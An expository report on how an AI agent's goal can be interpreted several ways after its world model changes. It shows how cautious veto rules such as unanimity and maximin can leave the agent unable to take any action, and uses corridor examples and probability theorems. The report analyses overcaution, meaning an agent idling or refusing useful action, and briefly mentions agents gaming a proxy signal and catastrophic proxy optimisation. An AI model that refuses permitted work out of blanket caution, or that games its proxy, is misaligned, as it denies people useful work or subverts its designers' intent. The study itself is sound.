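# How one interpretation of a goal can block every action an agent could take

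## Goals, world models and the power of a single veto

An artificial agent that plans needs a model of its surroundings and a goal defined in terms of that model. When the model changes, as it does for any agent that learns, there may be several ways to interpret the old goal in the new model, and the agent's design may not determine which one its makers meant. A cautious designer can have the agent take only actions that are satisfactory under every candidate interpretation. This guards against acting on a wrong interpretation, but it can also leave the agent with no permitted action, because each available action may be bad under at least one interpretation, even if it is good under all the others.

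### One goal in two world models

A world model is the agent's description of what states the world can be in and how actions change them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an ontology and uses a simple kind with a finite list of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and each state determines the probability of what the agent will observe. A utility function gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is for the goal. These numbers are attached to the states of one model, so if the agent replaces that model, its utility function may no longer apply to anything.

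De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. If the agent adopts such a model, its predictions improve, but it can no longer score any state. Defining the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs would avoid this problem, because those inputs stay the same from model to model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about changes in the environment, and the agent may learn to manipulate a signal that stands in for those changes.

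So the goal needs translating. De Blanc's method builds a map from new states back to old ones and uses it to score each new state. Often more than one translation looks defensible. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent with the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. If the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, the agent may later discover nuclear physics and learn that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, with two extra neutrons. The old utility function doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts, because the programmers didn't know enough to consider the question. The article compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which could remain a question of value even if we knew all the facts about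 their brains.

A strictly literal translation would count only indivisible carbon atoms. The new world contains none, so every outcome in it would get the same score. No programmer would want this translation, but the article argues that an agent built in the obvious way would in effect end up with it.

Each candidate translation of the old utility function into the new world model is an interpretation, and the interpretations that the agent's rule takes into account make up its interpretation set. The shift is how far the new world model or situation is from the one in which the goal was set. A shift can occur without new physics, because an agent can keep its world model and still enter a situation its designer never considered.

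### Why anyone would want a veto

The agent could instead pursue the most likely interpretation, but a wrong guess may do irreversible harm, and the harm grows with the agent's skill. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this worry. In its model, the agent knows its environment thoroughly but maximises a proxy for the designer's true preferences over outcomes. The paper defines catastrophe as value falling below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy that anyone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, which the paper treats as roughly the value of the world before the agent arrived. The second, which is much lower in the cases the paper focuses on, is the value that results when a very capable agent optimises a goal unrelated to the designer's.

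Under the paper's conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent below that threshold, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour stays safe because serious damage takes competence. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software. If it does nothing, the utility company keeps the value it already had, and if it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a change accepted.

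That asymmetry is the best argument for a veto, because waiting forgoes a gain while expert pursuit of the wrong goal can destroy what already exists. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes, so waiting may not be the only safe course. Their theorems concern an agent with a single fixed objective, so they give a reason to consult many interpretations but don't show how a rule that does so would behave.

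### Two cautious rules

Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the interpretations in the set and uᵢ(a) for the score of action a under the i-th. The default action, d, is what the agent does when nothing else is permissible: waiting, stopping or keeping to its present course. An action is acceptable under one interpretation if it scores at least a stated threshold t, or, in another version, at least as well as the default. The unanimity rule makes an action permissible only if it is acceptable under every interpretation in the set:

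a is permissible if and only if uᵢ(a) ≥ t for every i (or uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(d) for every i).

The maximin rule sets no bar. It chooses the action whose lowest score under any interpretation is highest:

choose the a that makes minᵢ uᵢ(a) as large as possible.

Decision theorists developed maximin for uncertainty about the state of the world. *Maximin Safety* (2015) takes the minimum over possible states, with one known utility function throughout, so all the scores share a scale. Taking the minimum over interpretations instead adds the assumption that scores from different utility functions are comparable. A −2 under one interpretation is worse than a −1 under another only if somebody has fixed a common scale for both. The unanimity rule with the default as its benchmark doesn't need a common scale, because it compares a with d under each interpretation separately.

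Unanimity and maximin also differ in how many pairs of options they rank. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) apply both rules to a set of probability distributions rather than a set of goals. Unanimity ranks one option at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution, so it leaves many pairs unranked, while maximin ranks every pair. They interpret unanimity as describing the choices that a decision maker can convince others are right, and maximin as describing the choices that others cannot convince her are wrong. *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, is closer to the case of a set of goal interpretations because it uses a set of utility functions. It shows that such a set can represent preferences that leave some pairs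 unranked, if those preferences obey the other standard axioms.

### Four actions, three interpretations

Suppose an agent can do A, B or C, or wait, and has three interpretations of its goal.

| Action | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| B | −1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, A, B and C are equally good and much better than waiting. Maximin still picks waiting, because its 0 is the highest number in the last column. The unanimity rule with waiting as its benchmark also picks waiting, because A scores below 0 under u₂, B under u₁ and C under u₃.

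Each action fails under only one interpretation, which is different for each action. That interpretation has a veto, because it rules the action out however well the action scores under the others. If u₂ were removed from the set, A would become permissible, with scores of 8 and 3. How badly the action fails hardly matters, and neither does the probability of the interpretation. If the agent were 98 percent sure of u₁ and gave the other two 1 percent each, the expected score of A would be 7.85, but the agent would still wait under both rules because neither uses probabilities. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves a general version for maximin over moral theories. For any share of credence, however small, there are cases in which theories holding no more than that share determine the whole ranking of actions.

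Maximin favors waiting partly because it ignores how much better the other actions could score. Minimax regret is a cautious rule that takes this into account. It calculates an action's regret under each interpretation, which is the gap between the action's score and the best score available, and then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this criterion with maximin, though the two agree only in special cases. In the table, the largest regrets are 8 for A, 9 for B, 5 for C and 8 for waiting, so minimax regret picks C.

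The table also assumes that the agent must settle on one action. If it can instead roll a die that gives A, B and C an equal chance, the expected scores under the different interpretations are 4, 3 and 2, all better than waiting. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses committees whose members each maximise their own utility function, and reports the argument that such members would make contracts with one another until the whole group maximised a single function. The die roll is one bargain they could make. A designer who fears irreversible harm will probably not be reassured, because whichever action the die selects scores below zero under some interpretation.

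### Frozen, empty and tied

Paralysis can take three forms, and the table can produce all of them. With waiting as the benchmark the agent is frozen: only the default is permissible. (Waiting passes trivially, being at least as good as itself.)

If the rule instead requires a score of at least 1 under every interpretation, A, B and C fail as before, and waiting also fails because it scores 0 under each one, so the permissible set is empty. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) found the same structure in environmental and health law. The strong form of the precautionary principle calls for regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. But both regulation and inaction carry risks. For example, withholding a new medicine leaves patients with the disease, while releasing it exposes them to side effects. Sunstein argues that the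 principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including inaction, and that it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. A threshold rule can seem workable for the same reason if nobody checks whether the default of waiting meets the threshold.

An agent whose set of permitted actions is empty will still do something, even if it only stands still, so its designer has to specify what it does. Gilboa and colleagues point out that proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves many criminal cases undecided, and that a verdict of "not guilty" fills the gap without anyone having to prove innocence. An agent could likewise exempt its default action from the test, which turns empty paralysis into frozen paralysis. Or it could let a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy, choose the action.

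In tied paralysis, all actions have the same worst score, so maximin cannot choose between them. This happens if we add a fourth interpretation to the table that, like the literal reading of "diamond", gives every action the same score, and that score is −5. Every entry in the last column then becomes −5, even though the agent's choice makes no difference under the fourth interpretation. If the score is 0 instead, maximin chooses waiting again, so the outcome depends on where the zero point of an interpretation that ranks all actions equally happens to lie. Breaking the tie by the next-worst score also leads back to waiting. Ties can arise without such an interpretation too, whenever each action gets the lowest possible score under at least one interpretation.

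Maximin alone always selects at least one action from a finite list, because each action has a worst score and at least one of those scores is the highest. With an infinite list it might select none, since the worst scores might climb towards 1 without reaching it. So if a cautious agent has a finite list of actions and none is permissible, it must also be applying a threshold. Troffaes (2018) observes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. It cannot decide between actions when they all have the same worst score.

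### Unanimity to permit and unanimity to forbid

A rule can demand agreement and have nearly the opposite effect. Suppose it forbids an action only when one and the same alternative scores higher under every interpretation:

a is forbidden if and only if there is some b with uᵢ(b) > uᵢ(a) for every i.

Unlike the unanimity rule, which lets a single dissenting interpretation block an action, this rule rejects an action only if another beats it under every interpretation. In the table no action beats another in all three columns, so the rule permits all four. It always permits at least one action from a finite list, because a chain of better alternatives can't loop back and must end somewhere, but the danger is that it permits too many.

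Troffaes calls the corresponding rule for probabilities "maximality" and applies it to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. One bet pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and the others pay more on one side than on the other. Maximality excludes only two bets and doesn't rank the remaining four. Maximin selects the bet that always pays 2.35, even though no probability in the range makes that bet the best.

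Waiting is in the same position in the table. The average score of A, B and C is positive in every column, so under any weighting of the three interpretations, at least one of these actions has a weighted score above zero. Troffaes also describes a stricter criterion, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability distribution in the set. If we use weightings of the interpretations instead of probabilities, E-admissibility permits A, B and C and excludes waiting, the one action that maximin selects.

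## A corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent believed

De Blanc tries out his method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is a row of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The example is small enough to work through by hand, and small changes to it produce both tied and empty paralysis.

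### Mapping five cells onto four

The old utility function gives 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the other three. De Blanc's stochastic map φ assigns each new cell a probability distribution over the old cells, so a new cell can count as half one old cell and half another. A new cell's score is the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities.

If the two models differed only in their labels, φ should match up the labels. Five cells can't be relabelled as four, so de Blanc looks for the map that comes closest. For this he needs a second map, from old cells to new ones. He writes it as φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so it is simpler to call it ψ. He then tests the pair of maps in three steps.

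1. Start in a new cell, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of a step left or right, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly.
2. Translate a new cell with φ and let the old model predict what the agent will see there. This should be close to what the new model predicts the agent will see.
3. Repeat both comparisons in the other direction, using the new model to imitate the old one.

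De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty for using an approximate distribution Q when the true one is P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) · log(P(s)/Q(s)), summed over the outcomes s.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and Q is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P. De Blanc uses each model's own predictions as P and the translated predictions as Q. In the corridor, every step and sensor reading is deterministic, so the divergence reduces to −log q, where q is the probability that the translated prediction gives to the correct result. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for q = 1, 0.69 for q = 1/2, 2.30 for q = 1/10 and infinite for q = 0. There are 27 penalties, 18 for movement and 9 for the sensors, and the best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total.

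De Blanc searched for the pair of maps with the lowest total by hill climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small changes that lower the total until no such change remains. The search can stop at a local optimum, a pair that no small change improves even though a very different pair would do better, and his program found several. The table below shows the best map φ from ten runs, with a last column added to show how the same map would translate a different goal.

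| New cell | Old cell, with probability | Score if the goal is old cell 4 | Score if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent should stand in cell 5, at the right end of the longer corridor, which de Blanc notes is also the intuitive answer. He observes that mapping a cell to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells but much less so of the new middle cell, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and otherwise lands mostly on one of its neighbours.

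Commenters in a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, questioned the method. One thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical problems about changing world models were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if P and Q trade places. There is a good answer for the corridor. If P and Q were swapped, any translated prediction that was less than certain would make the divergence infinite, and since four cells can't imitate five exactly, every map would be infinitely bad. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, still lists translation between mismatched models as a problem.

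### One step from the end

De Blanc mentions a second answer, which he says requires "stretching plausibility a bit". The agent might stand one step from the right end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. That puts it in new cell 4, which is three steps from the left wall, as the old goal cell was. If the designer wanted the agent next to a power socket three steps in, cell 4 would be the right place.

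His criterion can't select this answer. Suppose φ sent new cell 4 entirely to old cell 4. The old model would then predict that the agent sees the right end, while the new model predicts that it sees neither end, so q = 0 and the penalty is infinite. Matching the sensor predictions therefore ties the goal to the end wall. A designer who isn't sure the goal was about the wall has two interpretations, and applying the criterion won't resolve that doubt.

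De Blanc proposes no veto rule, so what follows is this report's extension of his example. Let u₁ be 1 if the agent ends up in cell 5 and 0 otherwise, and let u₂ be 1 if it ends up in cell 4 and 0 otherwise.

| Final cell | u₁ | u₂ | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin between 4 and 5 (expected) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every cell has a worst score of 0, so all the cells tie under maximin, including cell 1, which is at the wrong end of the corridor and no good under either interpretation. Comparing the next-worst scores would remove cells 1 to 3 and leave cells 4 and 5 tied.

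The unanimity rule gives different results depending on its benchmark. If an acceptable cell must score 1, no cell is permissible. If a cell only has to score at least as well as staying put, an agent in cell 1 may move to cell 4 or cell 5, because neither is worse than cell 1 under any interpretation. Once the agent reaches either cell, it must stay there. Moving from cell 5 to cell 4, for example, would lower its score under u₁.

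### What a coin can guarantee

Randomising breaks the maximin tie. If the agent goes to cell 5 with probability p and to cell 4 otherwise, its expected score is p under u₁ and 1 − p under u₂. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected score of 1/2 whichever interpretation the designer meant, so a maximin agent that can randomise will prefer it to any single cell.

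This works because the two cells fail under different interpretations. If one interpretation gave both cells their lowest score, no mixture could have a higher worst-case score than the better cell alone. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) likewise finds that maximin leads a planner choosing between two actions, without knowing the true state of the world, to randomise in some problems but not in others.

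But the guaranteed 1/2 is only an average. As with the die roll between A, B and C, whatever the toss selects is bad under some interpretation. If the designer requires each outcome to meet a threshold above 0, however low, under every interpretation, both results of the toss fail.

The two verdicts come from doing the same two operations in different orders. Averaging over the coin first gives 1/2 under each interpretation, so the minimum is 1/2. Taking the minimum first gives 0 for heads and 0 for tails, so the average is 0. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice for agents with several objectives. It calls the first order "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". It also notes that the two orders give the same result when the function that combines the objectives is a weighted sum, which a minimum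 is not.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example very similar to the corridor. One action leads with equal probability to rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) on two objectives, and another leads to (1, 1) for certain. The agent's overall score is the product of the two rewards. Ignoring discounting, which affects both actions equally, the gamble's average rewards are (1.5, 1.5), with a product of 2.25, compared with 1 for the certain action. But the gamble's product is 0 in every run. The survey recommends averaging the rewards before multiplying them when the agent will repeat the choice many times and the rewards add up for the same user. It recommends multiplying the rewards within each run before averaging when there will be few runs, or when each run is for a different person, as with a patient who gets one course of treatment. By that test, the coin suits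 an agent that takes up a position in the corridor every morning for the same owner, who is content if it is in the right place half the time, but not an agent that does so once and can't undo the result.

People seem to find both orders natural. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) offered subjects a bet on a white ball, with a 49 percent chance of winning, and bets on green or yellow from a second urn that held those colours in unknown proportions. Some groups could also let a coin decide between green and yellow, which gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever is in the urn. With only the standard description, 14 of 54 subjects chose the coin. After a video that worked out the chance of winning for each colour of ball, 32 of 48 did. After a video that went through the two sides of the coin and noted that neither left a known chance of winning,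 18 of 44 did. The groups are small, but the videos described the same coin and differed only in whether they held fixed the colour of the ball or the side of the coin.

Kuzmics and colleagues also point out a commitment problem that is serious for an agent that keeps replanning. Suppose the coin sends the agent to cell 5. The worst score for going there now is 0, while the worst expected score for a fresh toss is 1/2, so the maximin agent prefers to toss again. The same is true after every toss, so the agent never sets off. A designer who wants to use the coin has to bind the agent to the first result.

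Some theorists doubt that such a toss is a hedge at all. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) describes a decision maker who dislikes randomising before the uncertainty is resolved, because whichever bet the lottery selects will still be ambiguous. Its example is a coin toss between a bet on the temperature in Athens and a bet on the temperature in Beijing, for someone who knows neither city. In this account, only randomising after the uncertain event evens out the payoffs. The corridor agent has to walk somewhere before anyone tells it which cell the designer meant, so on this view its coin only adds a second source of uncertainty.

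### A goal away from the walls

Some of the trouble in the last example comes from all-or-nothing scores, under which standing one cell away is as bad as standing at the far end. Suppose instead that the goal is old cell 2 and that the designer accepts any cell within one step of the target. The sensors are less help here, because the agent sees the same thing in every cell between the ends. It can identify the target only by its position relative to the walls, and there are several ways to describe that position. In a corridor of m cells, three of them are:

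- one step from the left end, which is cell 2;
- two steps from the right end, which is cell m − 2;
- a third of the way along, which is the point 1 + (m − 1)/3.

In a four-cell corridor, all three descriptions pick out cell 2, so whoever set the goal in the old world model had no reason to choose between them.

People use similar descriptions, even though these may look contrived. In *Geometric determinants of human spatial memory*, Hartley, Trinkler and Burgess (2004) showed people an object in a virtual rectangular arena, took them out, and sometimes changed the arena's size or shape before asking them to mark where the object had been. The marks tended to fall between the point at the original distances from the nearby walls and the point that preserved the original ratio of distances between opposite walls. People more often preserved the distances when the arena had grown or the object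 had been near an edge, and the ratios when the arena had shrunk or the object had been near the centre.

*Category boundaries modulate memory in a place-cell-like manner* (Theves, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect without a physical space. Its 46 participants learned a category of images defined by numbers of dots and stripes, and memorised five examples. After the researchers stretched the category in one dimension, the participants' memories of the examples shifted along that dimension. Fixed ratios predicted the shifts better than fixed distances, and a model based on neurons that respond to boundaries predicted them better than either. Both experiments concern memory, so they don't show what a person would want from a goal, but they make it hard to dismiss either kind of description as something no designer could have had in mind.

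Now apply the unanimity rule. A cell is permissible only if it is within one step of all three targets.

| Cells in corridor (m) | One step from the left | Two steps from the right | A third of the way | Permissible cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2⅓ | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2⅔ | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | none |

Each cell added to the corridor removes one permissible cell. At m = 6 the agent can still stand in cell 3, a compromise much like the ones Hartley and colleagues saw. At m = 7 the permissible set is empty, even though cells 2, 3 and 4 are each acceptable under two of the three interpretations.

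The general condition is easy to derive. Let the tolerance be r steps, where r is a whole number, and let m be at least 4. A cell x within r steps of cell 2 can be no further right than 2 + r, and a cell within r steps of cell m − 2 can be no further left than m − 2 − r. Some cell satisfies both conditions only if

m − 2 − r ≤ 2 + r, that is, m − 4 ≤ 2r.

The agent is paralyzed once m − 4, the number of cells it didn't know about, exceeds 2r. That number is a simple measure of the shift here, though other situations need more general ones. With no tolerance, one extra cell leaves no action permissible. A tolerance of one step fails once the corridor is seven cells long, two steps at nine and three steps at eleven.

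A designer might object that the tolerance should grow with the corridor. One step was a third of the length of the original corridor, measured from the first cell to the last, so perhaps a third of the length should always be acceptable. That only delays the problem. The distance between the two outer targets grows by one step for each new cell, while twice the tolerance grows by two thirds of a step, and from eleven cells onwards no cell is permissible. (Nine cells fail as well, because the small overlap falls between cells 4 and 5.)

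If each interpretation instead scores cells by how close they are to its target, maximin always picks a cell near the midpoint of the two outer targets. This is cell 3 or 4 in a corridor of seven, and cell 50 in a corridor of a hundred. The agent is never stuck, but in the long corridor it walks to a cell 48 steps from each outer target. A designer who had either target in mind would regard this as a failure, and the unanimity rule would have prevented the move.

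### Why the middle interpretation never matters

The derivation used only two of the three interpretations. The target a third of the way along always lies between the other two, and is in fact their weighted average:

1 + (m − 1)/3 = ⅔ · 2 + ⅓ · (m − 2).

The distance from any cell to this target is therefore at most two thirds of its distance to cell 2 plus one third of its distance to cell m − 2. If both of those distances are at most r, so is the distance to this target, and any cell that is acceptable under both outer interpretations is also acceptable under the middle one. The designer could add a hundred more targets between cell 2 and cell m − 2 without changing the set of permissible cells.

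Removing an outer interpretation greatly changes the length of the longest corridor in which some cell is still permissible. With a tolerance of one step, the longest corridor for each set is as follows.

| Interpretations in the set | Longest corridor with a permissible cell |
|---|---|
| All three | 6 |
| One step from the left, two steps from the right | 6 |
| Two steps from the right, a third of the way | 7 |
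| One step from the left, a third of the way | 10 |

The last three sets each contain two interpretations, but their limits differ because their targets move apart at different rates. Each new cell widens the gap by one step in the first pair, two thirds of a step in the second and one third in the last. In a single row of cells, two interpretations are always enough to block every action if any set can. Goals with more dimensions can need larger sets.

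The number of interpretations can also grow without creating a conflict. Suppose the designer is sure that cell 2 is a good place to stand and unsure only how strictly to take the goal. The interpretations might be "cell 2", "cells 2 to 3", "cells 2 to 4" and so on to the end of the corridor. Each range contains the one before it, and all of them contain cell 2, so that cell remains permissible even if the corridor has a thousand cells and the set has 999 interpretations. Only the narrowest range limits what the agent may do. By contrast, the two interpretations "cell 2" and "cell 5" are enough to paralyze the agent with a tolerance of one step, because no cell is close enough to both.

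The carbon-14 question from the diamond example is nested in this way. Every diamond made of ordinary carbon counts whether or not carbon-14 does, so a cautious agent can satisfy both interpretations by using only ordinary carbon, though this leaves some material unused. The literal interpretation is narrower still, because nothing in the new world model meets it. If the set of interpretations includes it and the agent must make at least one diamond that counts under all of them, no action is permissible.

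## What happens as more interpretations are added

In the corridor example, the agent could still act under 999 nested interpretations, but two that disagreed could paralyze it. The number of interpretations mattered little because we could see how they were related. A designer who generates candidate interpretations in bulk can't see this, and has to ask the rougher question of how many a cautious rule can include before it permits no action. We can use probability theory to answer this if we treat the interpretations as random draws, but the answer depends heavily on how the draws are related.

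In *Veto Players*, the political scientist Tsebelis asks a similar question about governments. He classifies political systems by how far they let political actors veto policy, and argues that the status quo becomes harder to change as those actors become more numerous or further apart ideologically. For random interpretations, we can calculate how quickly the status quo becomes harder to change as more are added.

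### Independent verdicts

Suppose each of n interpretations independently allows a given action with probability p. The probability that all of them allow it is pⁿ. If p = 0.5, this is 1 in 32 with five interpretations and 1 in 1,024 with ten.

The agent needs only one acceptable action, though, and may have many to choose from. If there are M actions, and the verdicts on different actions are also independent, at least one action is permissible with probability

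1 − (1 − pⁿ)^M.

With 1,000 actions, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Interpretations (n) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 66 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The expected number of permissible actions is M · pⁿ, which drops to 1 when

n = ln M / ln(1/p).

For 1,000 actions, this crossover comes at about 10 interpretations if p = 0.5 and about 66 if p = 0.9. The chance that the agent has a permissible action drops steeply around the crossover. At p = 0.5, about six more interpretations lower it from 95 percent to 5 percent, whether the agent has a thousand actions or a billion.

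Giving the agent more actions doesn't help much. Going from a thousand actions to a million only moves the crossover from 10 interpretations to 20, and the agent would need about 10³⁰ actions for 100 interpretations. Making the interpretations more lenient helps far more. At p = 0.99, a thousand actions are enough for almost 700 interpretations.

### Copies, shared standards and opposed verdicts

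All of this assumes that the interpretations are independent, which real ones are unlikely to be. Suppose a set of 15 consists of five distinct interpretations, each in three different wordings. A reworded copy can't veto an action that the original accepts, so an action passes with probability 0.5⁵ rather than 0.5¹⁵. We should expect about 31 of 1,000 actions to pass, compared with 0.03 for 15 independent interpretations. The nested interpretations in the corridor are an extreme case of this overlap.

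Interpretations can also agree without being copies, because some actions are good by almost any standard. Suppose each interpretation accepts a given action with probability q, where q varies by action and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average acceptance rate is still one half, but the chance that all n interpretations accept an action is the average of qⁿ over all values of q, which is 1/(n + 1). With 15 interpretations, about 62 of 1,000 actions pass, and the crossover moves from 10 interpretations to about 1,000. A designer who measured only the average acceptance rate couldn't tell this case from the independent one.

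The error can also go the other way. In the table of actions A, B and C, two thirds of the verdicts were favourable, but a different interpretation vetoed each action, so only waiting passed. If the verdicts had been independent with the same acceptance rate, at least one of the three actions would have passed about 65 percent of the time.

Actions can also be near-copies. If the agent's 1,000 actions are minor variants of ten plans, and each interpretation blocks either every variant of a plan or none of them, the agent effectively has ten actions. At p = 0.5, the crossover then comes at about three interpretations.

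### Improving on the present course

The formula above treats actions as separate items on a list, but many agents adjust quantities. For example, an agent might run a building with d settings, such as the heating in each part, and leave them all alone by default. An adjustment x is a list of d numbers, one for each setting. Under a linear interpretation i, its score is gᵢ · x, where each entry of the vector gᵢ is the amount the score rises per unit increase in that setting. The default, x = 0, scores 0, so an adjustment improves on it under every interpretation if gᵢ · x > 0 for every i.

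The probability that such an adjustment exists follows from a theorem in Wendel's *A Problem in Geometric Probability* (1962). Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give it in a general form with two conditions:

- Reversing any of the vectors, so that gᵢ becomes −gᵢ, leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged.
- With probability 1, any d of the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others.

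Then, for n > d, a common improving direction exists with probability

[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Kabluchko and Tarasov's version concerns whether some weighted average of the vectors equals zero. This is the same question. If a weighted average of the gᵢ is zero, no x can score above zero under all of them, because the same weighted average of its scores has to be zero. If no weighted average is zero, a standard result in geometry guarantees that a suitable x exists.

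*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out that the formula is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. This shows that the probability is exactly 1/2 when there are n = 2d interpretations. There are then 2d − 1 tosses, an odd number, so either heads or tails must have a majority, and the two are equally likely. Tails has the majority when there are at most d − 1 heads.

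For a building with ten settings, the probabilities are as follows.

| Interpretations | Probability of a common improving direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.0005 |

With ten interpretations or fewer, the agent can always find an improvement, because it has at least as many settings to adjust as interpretations to satisfy.

A case with two settings and four interpretations shows why the probability falls. Under each interpretation, the good adjustments lie on one side of a line through the default. The four lines cut the plane into 8 wedges. Reversing an interpretation swaps the good and bad sides but leaves the line in place, and the symmetry condition makes all 16 combinations of reversals equally likely. In 8 of the 16, one wedge lies on the good side of every line, so the probability is 1/2. Each further interpretation doubles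 the number of combinations but adds only two wedges. With ten interpretations there are 20 wedges for 1,024 combinations, and the probability is about 2 percent.

Adjustments in the same wedge all get the same verdicts, so having infinitely many to choose from doesn't guarantee the agent a permissible one, as it would have under the earlier formula. More dimensions do help the agent, because each extra setting moves the halfway point up by two interpretations.

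If no direction of adjustment raises the score under every interpretation, then under Wendel's conditions every adjustment almost certainly lowers it under at least one. An agent that follows either the maximin rule or the unanimity rule with the default as its benchmark will then leave the settings unchanged.

*On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) finds that the drop happens around n/d = 2, in a window whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With ten settings, the probability falls from 95 percent at 14 interpretations to 4 percent at 29. With 100 settings, a similar fall happens between about 180 and 225 interpretations. The paper also finds that the correction to Wendel's formula is exponentially small in d for some distributions that violate the second condition, such as vectors whose entries take only a few values.

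### When interpretations mostly agree

Under Wendel's symmetry condition, each interpretation is as likely as its exact opposite. That is unrealistic when the interpretations are all attempts to translate the same goal. If the goal is to keep a building comfortable, for example, the interpretations won't split evenly on whether to heat it to 40 degrees.

*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) considers vectors drawn independently from the same distribution, without assuming symmetry. It cites a theorem by Wagner and Welzl that, for continuous distributions, blockage is never more likely than in the symmetric case. Wendel's formula therefore gives the highest possible probability of blockage for these distributions, and a set needs at least 2d interpretations before that probability can reach one half.

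Their own main result limits how long agreement can last. Let α be the share of interpretations that fail to gain from the least controversial adjustment, and let N be the smallest number of interpretations for which blockage has a probability of at least 1/2. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that

1/2 ≤ α · N ≤ 3d + 1.

If 1 percent of interpretations block even the least controversial adjustment to the ten settings, N is between 50 and 3,100. If 0.1 percent do, both limits are ten times as high. Greater agreement therefore allows many more interpretations to be added before the agent is paralyzed, but as long as α is above zero, a large enough random set will almost certainly block every action.

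### How few interpretations it takes to block everything

In the corridor, whenever a set of interpretations left no permissible cell, two of them alone were enough to rule out every cell. This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, which concerns convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For an interpretation, this means that any compromise between two acceptable adjustments is also acceptable. *Voting in agreeable societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) states that, given more than d convex sets in d dimensions, if every d + 1 of them share a point, then all of them share a point. The paper applies this to voters who each approve a convex set of political platforms. If every group of d + 1 voters can agree on a platform, some platform suits everyone.

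The contrapositive of the theorem is that if no action is acceptable under all the interpretations, some group of at most d + 1 of them rules out every action, where d is the number of settings. Three interpretations are enough when there are two settings, and eleven are enough when there are ten. The designer of a paralyzed agent can therefore explain the paralysis with a short list of interpretations, even if there are thousands in total.

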